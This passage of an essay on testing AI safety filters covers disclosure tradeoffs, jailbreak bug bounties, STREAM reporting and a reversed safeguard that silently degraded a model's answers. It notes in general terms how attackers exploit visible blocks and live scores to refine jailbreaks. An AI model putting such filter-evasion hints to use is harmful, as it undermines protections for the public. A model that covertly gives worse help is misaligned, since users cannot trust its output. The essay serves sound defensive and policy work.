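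The industry's role in AMTSO also led to a lawsuit in 2018, when the testing company NSS Labs accused AMTSO and three vendors of conspiring against testers who didn't follow the new protocol. The case ended without a trial. A standards body in which the tested companies have a large say will attract such accusations, fair or not, and Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale has already drawn similar criticism.

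Filter customers could also copy a simple tool from antivirus users. The EICAR test file is a harmless string of 68 characters that antivirus products are supposed to detect as if it were malware, so anyone can check that the software is switched on. A similar harmless phrase for AI filters would let a hospital or school confirm that its cloud provider had connected the filter properly. This test would not measure the filter's quality, but it would catch set-up faults that make even a perfect classifier useless.

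Antivirus testing is weakest as a precedent for the most dangerous attackers. It mainly uses malware that is already circulating, while a serious criminal can adjust a new program until it gets past a particular product. Tests modelled on it would suit filters for content moderation and well-known jailbreaks. For filters meant to block help with biological weapons, such tests would be only a cheap first round, before people with the right expertise spend weeks trying to break them.

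## What developers and testers should disclose

Weeks of expert attacks on a filter do a customer little good if the results stay private. But if the red team published everything it learned, the next attacker could start where it stopped. The items a developer or tester could disclose differ a lot in who can use them:

| Item | Who can use it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's existence | Users wondering why an answer changed | Almost nothing, since the first block gives it away |
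| Blocked categories | Customers choosing a product, and testers writing test items | Which topics to disguise |
| Error rates | Customers and regulators comparing products | The weakest topics and languages, if the results are broken down |
| Test design | Researchers checking the result | Which attacks nobody tried |
| Threshold | Certifiers, and customers who set their own | Little without the scores |
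| Training data | Assessors looking for gaps and leaked test items | What the filter has never seen |
| Red-team effort | Anyone judging what a clean result is worth | Roughly how long a break might take |
| Working bypasses | The developer, and others whose models share the weakness | A ready-made attack |
| Repair times | Customers and governments | How long a new bypass is likely to last |

### How much secrecy protects a filter

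In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers have since applied the idea to many other defences. Designs tend to leak, and a secret design gets less criticism from people who could help fix it.

Anthropic partly follows this principle. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that a probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes anything suspicious to a language model for a second check. The June bypass apparently didn't depend on knowing about this setup, since by Anthropic's account it amounted to asking the model to fix a codebase.

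However, a learned filter has no key to replace after a leak. Replacing a leaked key makes the old one worthless, but retraining a filter may close only the holes that the developer knows about. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. If a filter protects people mainly by delaying attackers, any detail that saves attackers time weakens it. Suppose an attacker has 300 kinds of disguise to try, and each takes two hours, for a total of 600 hours. If the developer publishes the filter's training data and the attacker sees that it covers 270 of them, trying the other 30 takes 60 hours.

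A disclosure does less harm when attackers could easily find out the same thing themselves. In an afternoon, they can discover which topics a filter blocks, so hiding the list mostly inconveniences honest users. Finding the gaps in the training data could take weeks, which is a good reason to keep the data private. Publishing a threshold of 0.4 is fairly safe, because the number means little to an attacker who sees only whether a request got through. Showing the live score for each request is not safe, because an attacker could see that a rewording lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7 and continue in that direction.

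Secrecy does much less for downloadable guard models, because attackers can read the scores on their own copies.

### Safeguards hidden from users

In June 2026, Anthropic tried a safeguard in Fable 5 that gave users no notice when it stepped in. Users did see a notice when the model's filters for cybersecurity, biology or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) stepped in, but this safeguard targeted people building frontier language models. Interconnects' launch-day post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, quotes the original system card's description of the safeguard, which would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or slightly modifying its weights, rather than switching to another model. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards.

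Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, in a document of more than 300 pages, but users couldn't tell when it was affecting them. The post's author, who builds models, wrote that Fable 5 could no longer be trusted for that work and accused the company of protecting its market position. The complaint about trust is hard to answer because a researcher whose experiment failed wouldn't know whether the idea was bad or Fable 5 had quietly given worse help.

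Two days after launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like those in the other areas. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic had thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

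The security reasoning had some merit. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers learn from visible blocks what to rephrase. But the silent monitor they tested did not change the answers. Silent monitoring reduces an innocent user's privacy somewhat, while silently making answers worse can ruin that user's work. Outsiders also can't check the false-alarm rate of a hidden intervention, because users don't report false alarms they can't see.

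A reasonable rule would let developers monitor silently but require a notice whenever a safeguard changes the answer. The notice can be brief. For example, Anthropic's API returns the category of a blocked request, so a programmer can see what happened without learning how close the request came to being allowed.

The system card now has a dated changelog that records the reversal, and other developers should keep one too. Keeping the old versions online would be better still. Anthropic replaced the original wording, so readers need an archived copy or a quotation to see what the company first said.

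### Published rules and published numbers

After the suspension, Anthropic published its list of what Fable 5's cyber filter should and should not block. Testers can score the filter against this list without guessing what the company intended. For example, debugging malware is listed as prohibited, while reverse-engineering it (taking it apart to see how it works) is listed as benign. A tester could write pairs of similar requests, one prohibited and one benign, and count how often the filter allows the first or blocks the second. An attacker could also use the list, by presenting malware debugging as reverse engineering, but most attackers would think of that anyway.

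The list is less useful for low-risk dual-use requests, because the filter deliberately blocks some and allows others, so a tester can't call either outcome an error. The list describes only intended behaviour, which can change, so readers also need dated measurements.

The published measurements are hard to interpret. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions, but this figure combines correct blocks with false alarms. According to the system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in one test without a system prompt. That test ran with model switching on, so requests that the filter handed to Opus 4.8 presumably counted as answered. If so, the filter could interrupt many harmless requests and the refusal rate would still be low.

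Relative improvements have a similar problem, because they don't show how often the filter still intervenes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. An 85% cut would leave the filter stopping 13.5% of biology questions if it had been stopping 90%, or 7.5% if it had been stopping 50%. A biologist choosing a model needs to know the remaining rate. Interventions also affect sales. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios they were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude.

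The system card contains a better measurement from ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the software engine behind Chrome. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The 410 runs covered only 41 flaws, so they are weaker evidence than 410 separate tasks. The number of turns before a flag is still worth publishing for any filter that guards an agent, because an attacker may keep whatever the agent finished before the block.

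Details about red-teaming can change what a headline figure means. Anthropic's launch post says that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, about 1,000 hours went into a public contest to attack Opus 4.8 behind similar filters. The private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, compared with about 100,000 in the public one. Participants couldn't use the API or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers may be able to do both. The result is still some evidence that the filters work, but it is weaker evidence than the launch post alone suggests.

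Testers can disclose a bypass without revealing how to repeat it. In the system card, the UK AI Security Institute says how long its jailbreak of Fable 5 took and what kinds of task it worked on, but doesn't give the prompts. The institute also warns against comparing that time with its results for other models. One of the most flattering results in the card comes from an unnamed partner, so readers can't judge the partner's skill or independence. That partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreaks.

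Keeping test items private stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting bad labels or irrelevant questions. Publishing a few representative examples would help while revealing little of the test.

### STREAM and what filters would add to it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. STREAM covers benchmarks but not red-teaming. The score reflects only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

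Two of its rules would be especially useful for filters. The developer must put all the required information in one document, which would have prevented the confusion over the 1,000 hours. The developer may also leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. This gives readers some assurance without making dangerous details public.

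*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted 23 criteria rather than STREAM's 28, apparently because some are alternatives. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23, no report did more than partly meet another 8, and no report met the other 7. All three lacked example questions, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

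Such omissions can hide important results. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the published result had hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

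All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were promoting their own standard, but they asked the companies to comment on their judgments. The reports date from spring 2025, and some have surely improved since.

Developers can defend some omissions on security grounds, but not all. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses a trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score. That would be 125%, but the report on Claude Opus 4 doesn't give the maximum possible score, even though publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

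Most of STREAM carries over to filters with small changes:

| STREAM group | What a filter report would give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attackers and harms the filter is meant to stop, with an example item, redacted if necessary |
| Test construction and grading | The number of harmful and harmless items, their sources, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed |
| Model elicitation | The versions of the filter and base model, the other safeguards switched on, and the attack methods |
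| Model performance | Recall and specificity, with uncertainty ranges |
| Baseline performance | The same test with the filter off, and with an older or rival filter |
| Results interpretation | The result that would have delayed the release, and any disagreement among testers |

Even the simplest of these items, such as the number of tasks, can matter. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The accompanying text doesn't include the number of tasks, and if there were 20, the 5% would be a single task.

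STREAM was written for reports on what a model can do, so it has no criterion for false alarms. A version for filters would need a false-alarm rate on traffic like the product's own, along with the threshold and the policy. It would also need recall on attacks that already defeat the base model, and the hours, access and pay of everyone on the red team, including those who found nothing. The report should also include what happens after a block, how long past bypasses took to fix, and which changes would make the results out of date.

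### Reporting a bypass

A researcher who finds a bypass often has no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed, and OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also worked on another company's model might not have been free to warn that company.

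Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button but received no acknowledgement and found no place to describe a method. SpaceXAI provided an email address for reporting model problems. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

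Anthropic has several programmes with HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, and they are easy to confuse. One is a bounty for ordinary flaws in Anthropic's software. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email instead. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another bounty in 2025, for universal jailbreaks of filters that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

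The third programme followed the Fable 5 suspension. Quartz (2026) reported the plan on July 1, and Anthropic launched the programme soon afterwards for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing, which is odd because Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell jailbreaks on the black market.

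Testing a filter usually breaks developers' usage policies, and legal protection is incomplete. In its security policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the policy in good faith, but it alone decides who qualifies. Jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope, so someone who reports one by email can't be sure the promise applies. A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case.

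### Why developers restrict reporting

The best reason for confidentiality is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they want the restriction to end after a fix or a set period. Researchers could then describe the method in general terms while withholding the full prompts and harmful answers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says the company aims to follow industry norms when it finds flaws in other people's software. Those norms commonly include a publication deadline, often 90 days, and researchers could reasonably ask for a similar deadline.

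Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's two-week repair of its cyber filter supports their argument, though it also increased false alarms. Even if a fix took a year, the developer would still benefit from knowing about the problem.

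The workload of reviewing reports is a more practical concern. Anthropic's security policy already warns that the company may close theoretical or false reports written by AI. A jailbreak programme open to everyone would probably attract many more such reports. A published severity rubric and a requirement to reproduce the bypass would filter out some of them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers have an unstated legal motive for ignoring reports. A written record of a danger could help someone sue the company for negligence, so ignoring a report may be legally safer than answering it. This is plausible, but SpaceXAI could equally have stayed silent because it had too few staff to answer its messages.

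Anthropic's more open approach to cyber jailbreaks has been attributed to the pressure it faced after the suspension. That probably played a part, but safety is also a reason to treat biology differently, since nobody can counter a pathogen as quickly as they can patch a software flaw. This justifies keeping the harmful answers secret indefinitely, but not hiding that a bypass existed or how long the repair took.

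In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them and alert every affected developer at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, but it depends on developers taking part. A clearinghouse would hold working bypasses for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for hackers, so it should delete the full prompts once developers have fixed the problem.

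### What each audience could receive

Some disclosures remain disputed because they would help attackers as well as customers. If a developer published error rates for each language, for example, a hospital could see that a filter is weak in Farsi, but so could attackers, who could then write in Farsi. The developer could instead give customers the rates privately and publish them after improving the filter.

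Governments need to know quickly about a serious bypass, and Quartz reports that Anthropic has promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities. But some agencies carry out cyberattacks themselves, so a developer might reasonably send the working prompts to a testing institute and only a description to everyone else.

| Audience | Could reasonably receive | Disputed |
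|---|---|---|
| Public | Which filters exist and what they block, overall error rates, test design, red-team effort, numbers of serious bypasses and repair times | Error rates for weak languages and topics, and methods of fixed bypasses |
| Customers | Everything the public gets, plus the threshold and policy in use, a notice for each changed answer and warning of filter updates | Scores for individual requests, and early warning of unfixed bypasses |
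| Assessors under agreement | Filter scores, access with the filter off, private test results and working bypasses | Full training data, and the right to warn other developers about a shared bypass |
| Governments | Full test results, prompt notice of serious bypasses and repair plans | Working prompts, especially for agencies that carry out cyberattacks |
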